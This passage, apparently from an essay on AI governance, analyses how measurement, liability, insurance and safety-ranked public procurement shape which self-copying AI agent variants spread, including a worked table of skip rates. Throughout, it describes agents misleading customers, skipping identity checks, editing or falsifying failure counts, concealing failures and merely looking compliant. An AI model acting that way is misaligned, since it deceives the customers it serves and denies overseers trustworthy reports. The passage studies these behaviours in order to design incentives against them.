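*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* recommends objective measures and an upper limit on how many copies success can earn. The customer-service company could count the identity checks recorded in its database instead of asking reviewers how careful an agent seems. It could also set a sales target and give no extra copies for exceeding it. An honest agent that already meets the target would gain nothing by misleading customers.

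Even with a ceiling, agents that fall short of the target can still gain by cheating. Objective measures also omit whatever is hard to count. In the simulated market that charged agents for tokens, accuracy collapsed because the measure, though objective, did not include it. The company would also need to count errors and later complaints, and to keep agents from editing the counts.

### Liability and insurance

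Liability makes a developer pay for harm that would otherwise fall on customers or strangers, so variants that cause less harm can become more profitable to copy. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such penalties when users can check a product at some cost to themselves. They found that AI becomes both safe and widely used when the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can still afford to check at least occasionally.

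When every product is safe, checking is wasted effort, so users drift towards blind trust. Developers can then profit from unsafe products unless the penalty is high enough. But if users have stopped buying AI altogether, a developer that pays for safety earns nothing in return, and penalties do not help because unsafe products are not selling either. Safe developers can win customers if users try products and check them. These checks can be infrequent. For example, a user who checks the first three results and then one in ten would make about 13 checks in 100 uses.

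Bashir and colleagues assume that developers face the penalty when people use their unsafe products. In practice, a customer who never learns that an agent misled them cannot sue, and a small company may go bankrupt before it pays for a large disaster. Raising damages can make up for poor detection only up to a point, because harsh penalties combined with frequent misjudgements favour agents that merely look compliant.

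Insurance can partly solve the bankruptcy problem by turning a rare, ruinous payment into a regular premium. If insurers charge more for variants with worse safety records, a company sees the cost every month as it decides which variants to copy. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require leading AI companies that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks.

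### Procurement that counts safety failures

A large buyer can change which agents earn more copies without waiting for a court ruling. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public contracts, especially in health and defence. Buyers could go further and count safety failures when they compare products.

Suppose public bodies buy a fifth of all copies of variants D, E and F, which skip identity checks on 1%, 5% and 10% of tasks respectively. Other buyers keep their existing preferences, and the average skip rate starts at 5.3%.

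| What public bodies buy | Copies left per copy of D | E | F | Average skipping in the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same mix as everyone else | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 5.9% |
| D and E equally | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 5.3% |
| Only D | 1.24 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 4.9% |

Banning the worst variant from public contracts barely stops the average from rising. Buying only the safest variant lowers the average, even though four-fifths of the market still prefers F. Procurement rules that rank products by safety can therefore achieve more than a minimum standard that most products pass.

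The buyer also needs failure counts that agents and developers cannot falsify. A ranking based on variant G's false records would place G above D. Counting reported failures gives developers a reason not to report them. A contract could reduce this incentive by penalising concealed failures much more heavily than reported ones, and by requiring logs from software that the developer does not control.
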